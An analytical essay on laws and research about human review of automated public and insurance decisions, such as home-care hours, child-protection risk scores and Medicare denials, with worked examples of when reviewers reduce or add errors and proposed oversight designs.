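Many harmful decisions can be made without such data. Big Brother Watch gives the example of England's 2020 school grades, which Ofqual calculated without it. Under the new articles, a regulator could in principle automate grades again and offer a human review to pupils who complain.

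Ministers may also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. Big Brother Watch fears they will accept superficial sign-off by people without the time or training to judge a case. They could also use the power to rule out such sign-off, for instance by declaring that a reviewer who can't open the file is not meaningfully involved. Until they make regulations, organisations and courts have to decide case by case whether human involvement is meaningful.

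### American rules on refusing care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower but specifies who must decide. It covers health insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that judgment. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers also may not let the software rely solely on data about groups.

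SB 1120 gives clear rules on authority, information and competence. It does not set a minimum time for each case, so a doctor could still rush through files. However, if she spent only a second or two on each, an inspector might doubt that she had considered the patients' medical histories.

Many older Californians get little from this law, because federal Medicare law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. They depend instead on rules from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Since January 2024, before a plan can refuse care, wholly or in part, as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise appropriate to that care must review the case. The plan must also consider the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes.

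CMS applied these rules to software in guidance from February 2024. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but it may not end the care based on the prediction alone. The main allegation about nH Predict describes almost exactly that practice. However, the guidance does not specify how much else a reviewer must consider for the decision to rest on more than the prediction.

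### Three hard cases

Three invented arrangements show what these rules cover. In the first, Leo's supervisor sees a risk score and follows it nearly every time. In the second, Mrs Dunn's nurse collects the answers, but nobody can change the resulting hours of care. In the third, the county uses a points table whose rules people wrote by hand. The two American health rules don't apply to child protection or county home care, so for those rules the supervisor is instead a doctor reviewing insurance claims, the nurse works for an insurer, and the points table is the insurer's.

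| Rule | Supervisor who nearly always follows the score | Nurse who can't change the result | Rule-based points table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated if she has no real influence | Solely automated | Probably covered |
| AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027 | Acceptable if she can override the score and has the necessary training | Probably a breach if the system is high-risk | Outside the Act if people wrote all the rules |
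| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Depends on whether her involvement is meaningful | Solely automated, but lawful if the conditions are met | Covered |
| California's SB 1120 | Lawful only if she considers the individual patient | A breach if care is refused without a qualified clinician's decision | Covered |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A breach if the prediction alone ends care | A breach if care is refused without a suitable professional's review | Covered |

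None of these laws sets a number of overrides that would prove the supervisor is making decisions, with good reason, because the number doesn't show whether she overrode the right cases. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 of 100 cases and two reviewers each override it five times, so both follow it 95 per cent of the time. One finds the five errors, while the other picks five cases at random and will usually miss all the errors and overturn five correct results.

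A high rate of agreement with the tool can still be a warning. If a supervisor has followed 2,000 scores in a row, the agency should find out whether she reads the files. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a tool for a benefit paid to people whose illness limits their work. An employee reviews each case and decides the claim, but Big Brother Watch reports that the department acknowledges in its risk assessment that staff might simply accept the tool's suggestion.

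The SCHUFA ruling avoids the problem because its test is how much the decision-maker relies on the score, not whether she was free to ignore it. If an outside company produced Leo's score and the agency followed it almost automatically, a European court could treat the score itself as the decision. Allegheny's practice looks much less like the German lender's, since its staff rejected about a third of the mandatory labels. The ruling was about credit, though, and courts may hesitate to apply it to child protection.

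**The nurse** has information, competence and perhaps an hour with Mrs Dunn, but no authority over the result. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, relied on similar involvement in 2020. That August, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reported that Ofqual denied making automated decisions on the grounds that teachers and exam-board officials took part. But a teacher who supplied a ranking could not stop the formula from lowering a pupil's grade.

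The new British wording makes Ofqual's argument harder to defend, because a human must be involved "in the taking of the decision", not just in preparing it. The same reasoning would apply to the Australian assessors and to the officials who must approve whatever level the software produces.

Such a decision can be lawful even if it is classified as solely automated, because a European government can pass a law authorising it. Article 22 guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, and leaves the safeguards for decisions authorised by law to the authorising law. Recital 71, a non-binding explanatory note in the GDPR, says human intervention should be available in any case. A human reviewer may also achieve little if the same law fixes the hours for each set of answers, because the reviewer could then only correct wrong answers.

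Kalev and Vranjanin argue that software following a fully traceable flowchart only executes a decision that people have already made, and that Article 22 should therefore not apply. Their examples include a website that accepts only American credit cards and software that rejects job applicants with less than three years' experience.

The argument works best when the rule depends on a plain fact and the organisation has openly chosen to let that fact decide. It is weaker for the points table, which turns a nurse's impression of how well someone washes into a number and adds it to others. Article 22 also refers to automated processing in general, with no exception for simple rules. The regulators' 2018 guidelines give speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as an example of automated decision-making, even though a speed limit is a very simple rule. Kalev and Vranjanin themselves report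 that the data protection authority in Saxony, a German state, applied Article 22 to software that ranked job applicants by predetermined criteria, though they think others should be cautious about following its approach.

The AI Act does exclude such rules. It defines an AI system partly by the system's ability to infer how to produce an output, and Recital 12 leaves out systems that only execute rules written by people. The county's points table would therefore need no human oversight under Article 14, even if it determined the care of every older person there. The Australian tool, which combines written rules with weights estimated from data, would be hard to classify.

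Such a gap could encourage agencies to choose rules over statistical models. Rules are easier for applicants to check, but Arkansas's formula and the Dutch repayment rule did severe harm without learning anything from data. SB 1120 avoids the problem by covering any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", and a law about home care could use the same words.

### Where the rules mention age

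Article 22 mentions no age group, and neither do the four British articles that replaced it. For the EU rule, children appear only in Recital 71, which describes solely automated decisions and then adds, "Such measure should not concern a child."

Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create a prohibition that the articles don't contain, so this wording isn't a ban, although it sounds like one. In their 2018 guidelines, the regulators accordingly advise organisations that, as a rule, they should not use the exceptions in Article 22 for children, but accept that it may sometimes be necessary, for instance to protect a child's welfare. A child-protection agency would say that all its decisions serve that purpose. Recital 71 therefore probably gives a child less protection from an automated decision by that agency, which could remove her from home, than from one by a bank.

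In General Comment 25 (2021), the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child also explained how the children's rights convention applies to digital technology. The committee warns that automated decisions can discriminate if they are based on biased, partial or unfairly obtained data. It asks governments to ensure that automated systems do not limit children's opportunities or development, and to make the child's best interests a primary consideration.

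The comment is authoritative guidance, not a treaty, and it does not require a human to make the final decision. Leo's lawyer could still use it in the hard cases, to ask whether a supervisor who follows every score has considered Leo's own interests at all. The lawyer could ask the same about a nurse who has no say over the result, or about a table of points, because the comment is not limited to machine learning.

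Older people have no treaty of their own and usually have to rely on words such as "vulnerable" or on rules that happen to cover them. The AI Act requires developers to consider whether a high-risk system could harm people under 18 or "other vulnerable groups", but doesn't name those groups. It also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, whether they are old or young, but the ban covers systems that seriously distort people's behaviour, not decisions about their care. The regulators' 2017 guidelines on assessing risks to personal data are among the few documents that list "the elderly" as people who may need special protection.

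Older people are sometimes better protected than children. The limits on health data apply to most decisions about older people's care, but an agency can score a family on its benefits history and earlier reports without using any health data. Medicare Advantage members, most of whom are 65 or over, also have a firmer right to a qualified human reviewer than Recital 71 gives any child. That right depends on the kind of decision, so younger disabled members have it too.

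The UK came closer to protecting people by their circumstances. Its 2025 Act created a legal ground for using personal data to safeguard a vulnerable individual, and Article 22B bans solely automated significant decisions that rely on that ground. Everyone under 18 counts as vulnerable. An adult counts if she needs care and support, faces neglect or harm, and can't protect herself because of those needs. That could include Mrs Dunn and Daniel on a bad day, but not Mr Hale, who can look after himself. But public authorities can't use this ground for their own tasks, so the ban wouldn't bind the council that sets Mrs Dunn's hours, though it would bind a charity that worries about her.

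## Whether human review works, and how it could be designed better

A law can give Mrs Dunn's case manager the power to raise her care from 14 hours to 20, but it can't ensure that case managers override the right decisions. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that people in this role usually can't tell which decisions to override, and that relying on them makes bad systems harder to get rid of.

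He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed the discretion of the official in charge, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues against all three approaches in four steps.

1. People are bad at judging when an algorithm's output is wrong.
2. Oversight policies depend on people judging it well.
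3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, without fixing them.
4. When such an algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the reviewer, who had little control over it, and the officials who chose it escape.

### How well the argument holds

Most of the evidence concerns the first step. Automation bias may lead people to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

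People also reject good advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a 2026 field experiment in college admissions, describes earlier research on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its forecasts even though it did better than the human alternative. According to Green, American judges have often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

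The usual remedies, explanations and training, have worked less well than hoped. In several experiments, explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. A score can also change what a reviewer thinks about. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and lay people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without noticing. Similarly, a case manager who sees a score based on answers about washing and dressing may think less about loneliness.

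However, some people do outperform the algorithm, including one group of judges in a study described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges. The researchers then trained a model on extra details from the case reports, such as whether the defendant was homeless. Adding these details made the predictions more accurate for the better judges' decisions and less accurate for the worse judges' decisions, which suggests that the better judges had made good use of such facts. Allegheny's hotline staff also caught errors when they had information that the tool lacked.

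The second step is easier to accept. Green found that the policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and that those that mention research on it usually do so to warn about over-reliance.

Green relies on examples for the third step. Allegheny County's human services department wrote that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their discretion. In the Loomis case of 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may only confirm what a judge would have done anyway, there is no reason to use it.

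In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly object that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human can see or change. These examples show how an oversight rule can shield a weak system from criticism, but they can't show how many agencies would have dropped their algorithms without the rule.

Green describes a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. It seems unfair to hold a detective mainly responsible for a system that his superiors chose. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a system without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who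 had such a choice.

Officials can shift blame even when no rule requires human oversight. Australia's health department took away its assessors' power to override the result, then attributed wrong funding levels to the assessors' answers. Abolishing human review would therefore not by itself make senior officials accountable.

### Experiments with people and software together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and software performed separately and together. The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and quality, so the researchers converted all 370 results to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average performances divided by the spread of individual results, adjusted slightly for small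 samples.

People with software did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with software did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But on the measures the researchers studied, people and software together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

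The losses came from decision tasks (*g* = −0.27), in which people chose from a fixed set of options, as a case manager does when she picks a band of care hours. In creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone (*g* = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, because there were only 34 results for creation tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

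Whether people or the software did better alone mattered even more. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the software alone when the software was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments on classifying birds, the software was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people only 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

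If an agency's software is more accurate than its staff, these results support Green, because a reviewer will probably make the decisions less accurate. But agencies often haven't shown that their software is more accurate. Nobody has published such evidence for the Australian funding tool, so these results give the government no reason to keep assessors from correcting it.

The losses in the same results are relative to the software working alone, and people's own performance improved most when the software was stronger than they were. The results therefore don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes.

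The average is also a poor guide to any particular office, because nearly all the variation between the results came from real differences between the experiments. Participants in the bird experiment worked from the same picture as the software, whereas a nurse who has visited Mrs Dunn has information that the software lacks. Every experiment also needed a way to score performance, and nobody has one for decisions about how many care hours a person should get.

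Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since studied generative AI, which produces text and other content. They excluded simple predictive models and rule-based tools, so their findings apply only indirectly to risk scores and points tables. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples, so the figures are provisional, but they suggest that newer software has not solved the problem. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the comparison can't prove that dividing the work was the cause.

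Reviewers may also do badly because nobody tells them when they are wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no information about which answers had been correct. Only ten of the papers included experiments that gave this feedback.

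With feedback, people and software together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure differed clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the software also explained its advice (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about them might explain the difference.

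Case managers get even less feedback than most of these participants, because no later event proves that 14 hours were too few. Berger and colleagues accept that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. But a county could make follow-up calls to people whose hours it had changed and send the answers to whoever made the decision.

Changing how software presents its advice may also help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend. They followed wrong recommendations less often when the software adapted the analysis it showed them than under the other arrangements tested. However, a short prediction task can't show whether the effect would last through a year of casework.

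### When a reviewer leaves more errors than she found

Suppose a county uses software to decide 1,000 applications for home care, and the software gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer reads every file and corrects 40 of the errors, but she also changes 45 of the 900 correct decisions (5 per cent) to wrong ones. She has overridden 85 decisions, so she is not simply rubber-stamping the software's output, but the county now has 105 errors, five more than it would have had without her review.

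If she spoils only 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she creates 18 new errors and the total falls to 78. Review reduces the number of errors when

c × e > s × (1 − e)

where *e* is the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* is the share of correct decisions that she spoils. A reviewer who corrects 40 per cent and spoils 2 per cent is useful only if the software is wrong in more than about 4.8 per cent of cases.

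Now suppose the developers improve the software until only 40 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong. The same reviewer corrects 16 and spoils about 19, which leaves 43 wrong. She is no worse at her job, but she has fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to spoil. Each time an agency changes the software, it therefore has to check again whether review helps.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the software refused 300 of the 1,000 applicants, 80 of them wrongly, and wrongly granted care to another 20. The reviewer who left 105 errors might have changed only refusals to grants, correctly in 40 cases and wrongly in 45. Wrongful refusals would then have fallen from 80 to 40, while wrongful grants would have risen from 20 to 65.

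If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful grant, her review reduced the total harm from 260 units to 185. It reduces harm as long as a wrongful refusal does more than 1.125 times as much harm as a wrongful grant. A strict reviewer could also leave 105 errors, by stopping all 20 wrongful grants, restoring care to 20 people and refusing 45 others who qualified. The total harm would then rise to 315 units.

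A wrongful refusal can leave someone unable to wash safely. A wrongful grant wastes money and, when money is short, may also delay care for someone else in the queue. If that person's need is just as urgent, the two errors are about equally bad, so wrongful refusals should not be given a much higher weight.

### What an effective reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reduce a system's risks.

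- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the case, the software and the results of stepping in.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and carry it out, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to prevent harm and gives proper weight to the other interests involved.

They hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. The conditions are a fair test of Green's worry about blame, because a case manager who could not change the hours, or could not have known they were wrong, is not responsible for them.

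The first two conditions resemble the authority and information that a human final decision requires. The other two explain how a reviewer who has both can still fail. After months in which the system makes no visible mistake, she may reasonably turn her attention elsewhere and then miss its first serious one. If her manager also judges her by how much the county spends, she has a reason to leave a low figure unchanged.

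Checking every decision can make human review less effective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or on points that the system was likely to award wrongly.

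The workshops recorded how people felt about the task, so they don't show which method finds the most errors. In Mrs Dunn's county, a reviewer could start with files within three points of a threshold, where a single wrong tick can halve someone's hours. The reviewer would still miss someone whose score is far from any threshold but whose form leaves out something important, so she should also read a random sample of the other files.

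### Software that may grant but not refuse

One way to use a reviewer's time better is to let software approve applications but never reject them. If the software would reject someone, it queues the file for a person to decide.

In the example, the reviewer would read 300 files instead of 1,000, and 27 per cent of them would contain an error instead of 10 per cent. If she still corrected 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly changed 5 per cent of the correct decisions, she would restore care to 32 people and wrongly grant it to 11. Errors would fall from 100 to 79. When she read all 1,000 files, 105 errors remained, because 90 per cent of the decisions were correct and she had more of them to get wrong.

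*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies the rule to humanitarian aid. The software ranks households and builds a queue for human review, but it is not allowed to reject anyone. Nowak tested it on an artificial population whose preferences he had fixed in advance, and has not trained it on real data. The tests show that the software can recover the patterns he built into that population, but they don't show whether people in need would get better decisions.

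The main objection is that a queue can amount to a refusal. If the county has money for 500 people, the last person in a queue of 1,000 may wait indefinitely without a decision she could appeal. A ranking can also put the wrong people at the bottom. Nowak reports that an aid programme in Togo, which ranked rural households by their phone data, missed 53 per cent of those it meant to reach. The rule therefore needs a deadline, after which the applicant receives provisional care or at least a decision she can contest.

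It also needs a definition of refusal. The software "granted" Mrs Dunn 14 hours, but if she needs 28, it refused her half of what she needs. A county could require a person to decide whenever the software gives someone fewer hours than they get now or than the nurse thinks they need.

The design suits care better than child protection. In child protection, false alarms and missed cases can both do serious harm, so neither result is safe to leave to software alone.

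### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

Another design hides the software's result until the reviewer has read the file and entered her own. If she enters 22 hours and the software then shows 14, she has to explain the difference to herself before she decides.

Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's output is meant to prevent anchoring, in which seeing a number draws a person's attention to facts that fit it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first. But participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not require this. An agency that chooses software by asking staff what they like may therefore choose one that protects applicants less well.

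The main objection to having staff record their own judgment before seeing the score is that they may defend whatever they wrote first, as caseworkers in Douglas County seemed to do. Teams in the trial by Grimon and Mills saw the score earlier, with better results for children, so child protection agencies should not require staff to judge first until a trial has compared the two approaches.

Even where the reviewer rarely changes her mind, the agency gains an independent human judgement to compare with the software's, and it can send the cases with the largest disagreements to a second person. Berger and colleagues also note that statistically combining independent judgements reliably does better than using either alone. But if a formula averaged the case manager's 22 hours with the software's 14 and the result were binding, no human would be making the final decision.

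### Overrides on the day of the visit

A reviewer who reads only the file can't learn that Mrs Dunn's daughter is moving away if the form has no question about it, but a nurse who visits Mrs Dunn at home can. A county could therefore let the nurse change the care hours during the visit and require her to write down why.

The best support for letting the nurse override the software comes from studies in which people had information the software lacked, such as those of judges and hotline staff. An early override also means the applicant doesn't have to manage with too little care during an appeal. If the nurse gives written reasons, the county can check whether the override is based on the applicant's circumstances or on the nurse's sympathy.

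But an obligation to give reasons can discourage the overrides it is meant to improve. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave a wrong result in place if changing it means filing a report and they can't think of a good explanation. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a member of a civil society organisation raises the same concern about Avola, a tool for caseworkers in the Netherlands. Caseworkers have the final say, but they must justify any departure from the tool's recommendation in a report that quality-assurance staff check. A practitioner interviewed for *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025) pointed out that the record would eventually show what the tool had recommended and that the worker had done something else.

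The county could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons whether the nurse agrees or disagrees with the result. If she sometimes has to explain why 14 hours are enough, agreeing no longer saves her work. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tests written justifications with students, who decide whether to accept eight AI suggestions, four sound and four flawed. To test the idea first, the county could give staff a similar mix of test files and count both the errors they catch and the correct results they wrongly change.

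### Sending doubtful cases to a central reviewer

A county can let nurses refer doubtful results to a small team of specialists, as Australia now does in a limited form, instead of giving every nurse an override. The team would decide similar cases consistently and could compare cases from different places. In Arkansas, a nurse might have seen only one patient with cerebral palsy lose an implausible number of hours of care. A central reviewer with 20 such referrals would have had good reason to suspect an error in the code.

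There is little direct evidence for this design, and Green lists supervisor approval of overrides among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. The design's main weakness is that the central reviewer has not met the applicant. If she sees only the answers the software used, she lacks the information that makes human judgement worth adding. The nurse would need to send an account of the visit with the file, and the applicant would have to wait for the reply.

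These drawbacks suggest dividing the work. A nurse could decide at once when she knows a fact that the form omits, because she is well placed to judge that kind of error. She could refer the case when the facts are right but the result still looks strange, because that kind of error may affect hundreds of people she will never meet.

### Appeals with an independent advocate

Some errors will survive every earlier check, and the person affected may not be able to contest them. Green objects that a right to human intervention after the decision puts the burden on people who may have neither the means nor the knowledge to use it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional using the software and neglects the person affected.

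An independent advocate could take over part of that burden. The county would send her every refusal, and she would contact the applicant without waiting for a complaint. After the review of queued files in the example, 257 refusals remain, 48 of them wrong. If 5 per cent of the people wrongly refused appeal on their own, two or three of the 48 will appeal. If the advocate reaches all 257 people and helps half of the 48 to appeal, the number rises to 24. At an hour per person, the calls would take her about seven working weeks.

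The appeal rates are invented, and the case for advocates rests mainly on this kind of reasoning. The reasoning also assumes that the official who hears the appeal can recognise an error, which Green doubts. An advocate can make errors easier to recognise by supplying facts that were never in the file.

An older person with capacity should be able to instruct or dismiss their advocate, while a child's advocate must be independent of both the parents and the agency. The child's advocate would also need access to some of the cases the agency closed, to find children whom a low score had wrongly cleared. That access raises a serious privacy problem for families that nobody has good reason to suspect.

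The main objection to appeals is that they come late. If a decision cuts existing care, the county can keep the old hours until the appeal ends. A new applicant like Mrs Dunn has no old hours to keep, so she would need a short deadline for deciding the appeal, or provisional help.

### A trial run without effect

Many of these errors would do no harm if an agency found them before the software affected anyone. In a silent trial, the software calculates a result for each real case, but the people deciding the case don't see it. Australia's consultants recommended such a trial before the funding algorithm took effect.

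Suppose Mrs Dunn's county runs its points table on 600 applicants without acting on the results, while nurses go on setting the hours. It finds that the table would have given 90 people much less care than the nurses did. The county can't tell from this alone whether the table or the nurses were right, but it knows which 90 homes to visit. It can also check whether most of the 90 have the same illness or live alone.

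The objection to this delay is that a child-protection agency that hides an accurate score for a year may miss children it would have protected had staff seen the score. The trial also can't measure how staff will behave once they see the score, so an agency needs a second stage in which it shows the score to some of them.

That second stage is hard to design because people change as they get used to software. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that assists people and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They propose measuring several effects separately.

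Suppose case managers who have never used the software get 80 of 100 test cases right, first-time users get 88, and those who have used it for a year get 84. When the county takes the software away from the experienced users, they get 74. The immediate gain is eight cases, which shrinks to a lasting gain of four as people grow used to the software. But the experienced users have also become worse at working without it, by six cases, and the county will notice this when the system fails.

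Wang and Baiocchi would measure all this by giving some staff the software throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times. A trial that shows the score in some cases and hides it in others can mislead, because the same person handles both kinds and carries habits formed with the score into cases without it. The Colorado trial assigned scores to households, so this could have skewed its results in either direction.

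### Proof before adoption

Green proposes to move the burden of proof from the reviewer to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to publish a report that justifies using one at all. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they are. For other uses, he asks how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

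| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; software only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only software | Mainly or only people; software only where research shows a benefit |

To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must pass a rigorous test on the task it will be used for and be open to inspection. The standard is higher when an error would do more harm. An untested points table for home care would belong in the top right-hand box, so Mrs Dunn's nurse would set the hours without it. A child-protection score that had passed such tests would belong in the bottom right-hand box, where evidence like the Colorado trial could justify showing it to staff.

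The agency must then prove that oversight works too. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap experiments with lay people, then running experiments with the staff who would use the tool, and monitoring after launch. If the agency can't show that its reviewers improve decisions, it must not cite them as a safeguard.

In a second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish the proposal for comment, as Missouri did with its home-care rule, and would have to answer the comments they received.

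Nobody has tested whether the whole procedure leads to better decisions, so Green's proposal lacks the kind of evidence he asks agencies to provide. The procedure is also expensive. A small county could not run several experiments for one points table, but a state could test a tool once and share the results. Local staff would still need a shorter test of their own, because their habits and caseloads may differ from those of the reviewers in the state's test.

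A more basic objection is that the existing human process would face no such test. If nurses' decisions are arbitrary, blocking an imperfect algorithm protects nobody. Green replies that an agency can reject a tool without keeping its existing process, and that it has other ways to limit officials' discretion. His procedure would be fairer if the report also had to show how accurate and consistent current human decisions were.

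Public approval has a particular weakness here because a four-year-old can't comment on a proposed rule, and someone who can't leave her house will probably miss the council meeting. Applicants for approval should have to seek out carers, young people who have been in care and older people who receive help at home.

### Consistency and the people who argue best

The Australian government worries that overrides bring back unequal treatment, and this concern applies to every design that lets people change a result. The concern is realistic, since American judges have treated Black defendants more harshly. Green considers the conflict between equal rules and individual judgement permanent, and thinks that policies which promise both without choosing between them cannot be fulfilled.

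Suppose a formula gives 100 people too little care, and half of them have someone who can argue for them. If 60 per cent of that half win an override, and 20 per cent of the others do, 40 people get the care they need. Without overrides, all 100 would be treated equally, but none would get the care they need. That is hard to defend if the county can afford to help the 40. But if the county takes the extra hours for the 40 from other people, those with no one to argue for them may end up with even less than the formula gave them.

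An agency can keep much of the benefit of overrides and reduce the unfairness by considering them without waiting for people to request them. The nurse should consider an override at every visit, and a reviewer should reopen a random sample of files from people who never complained. The agency should also compare override rates by race, age and district, and between people with and without a representative. If applicants with a representative win three times as often, as in the example, the agency should recheck the files of those without one.

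Repeated overrides can also improve the rule. If 30 nurses in a year write that a relative who used to help has moved away, the county should add a question about this to its form and decide how many extra hours the answer should add. Later applicants in that position would get those hours without having to persuade anyone.
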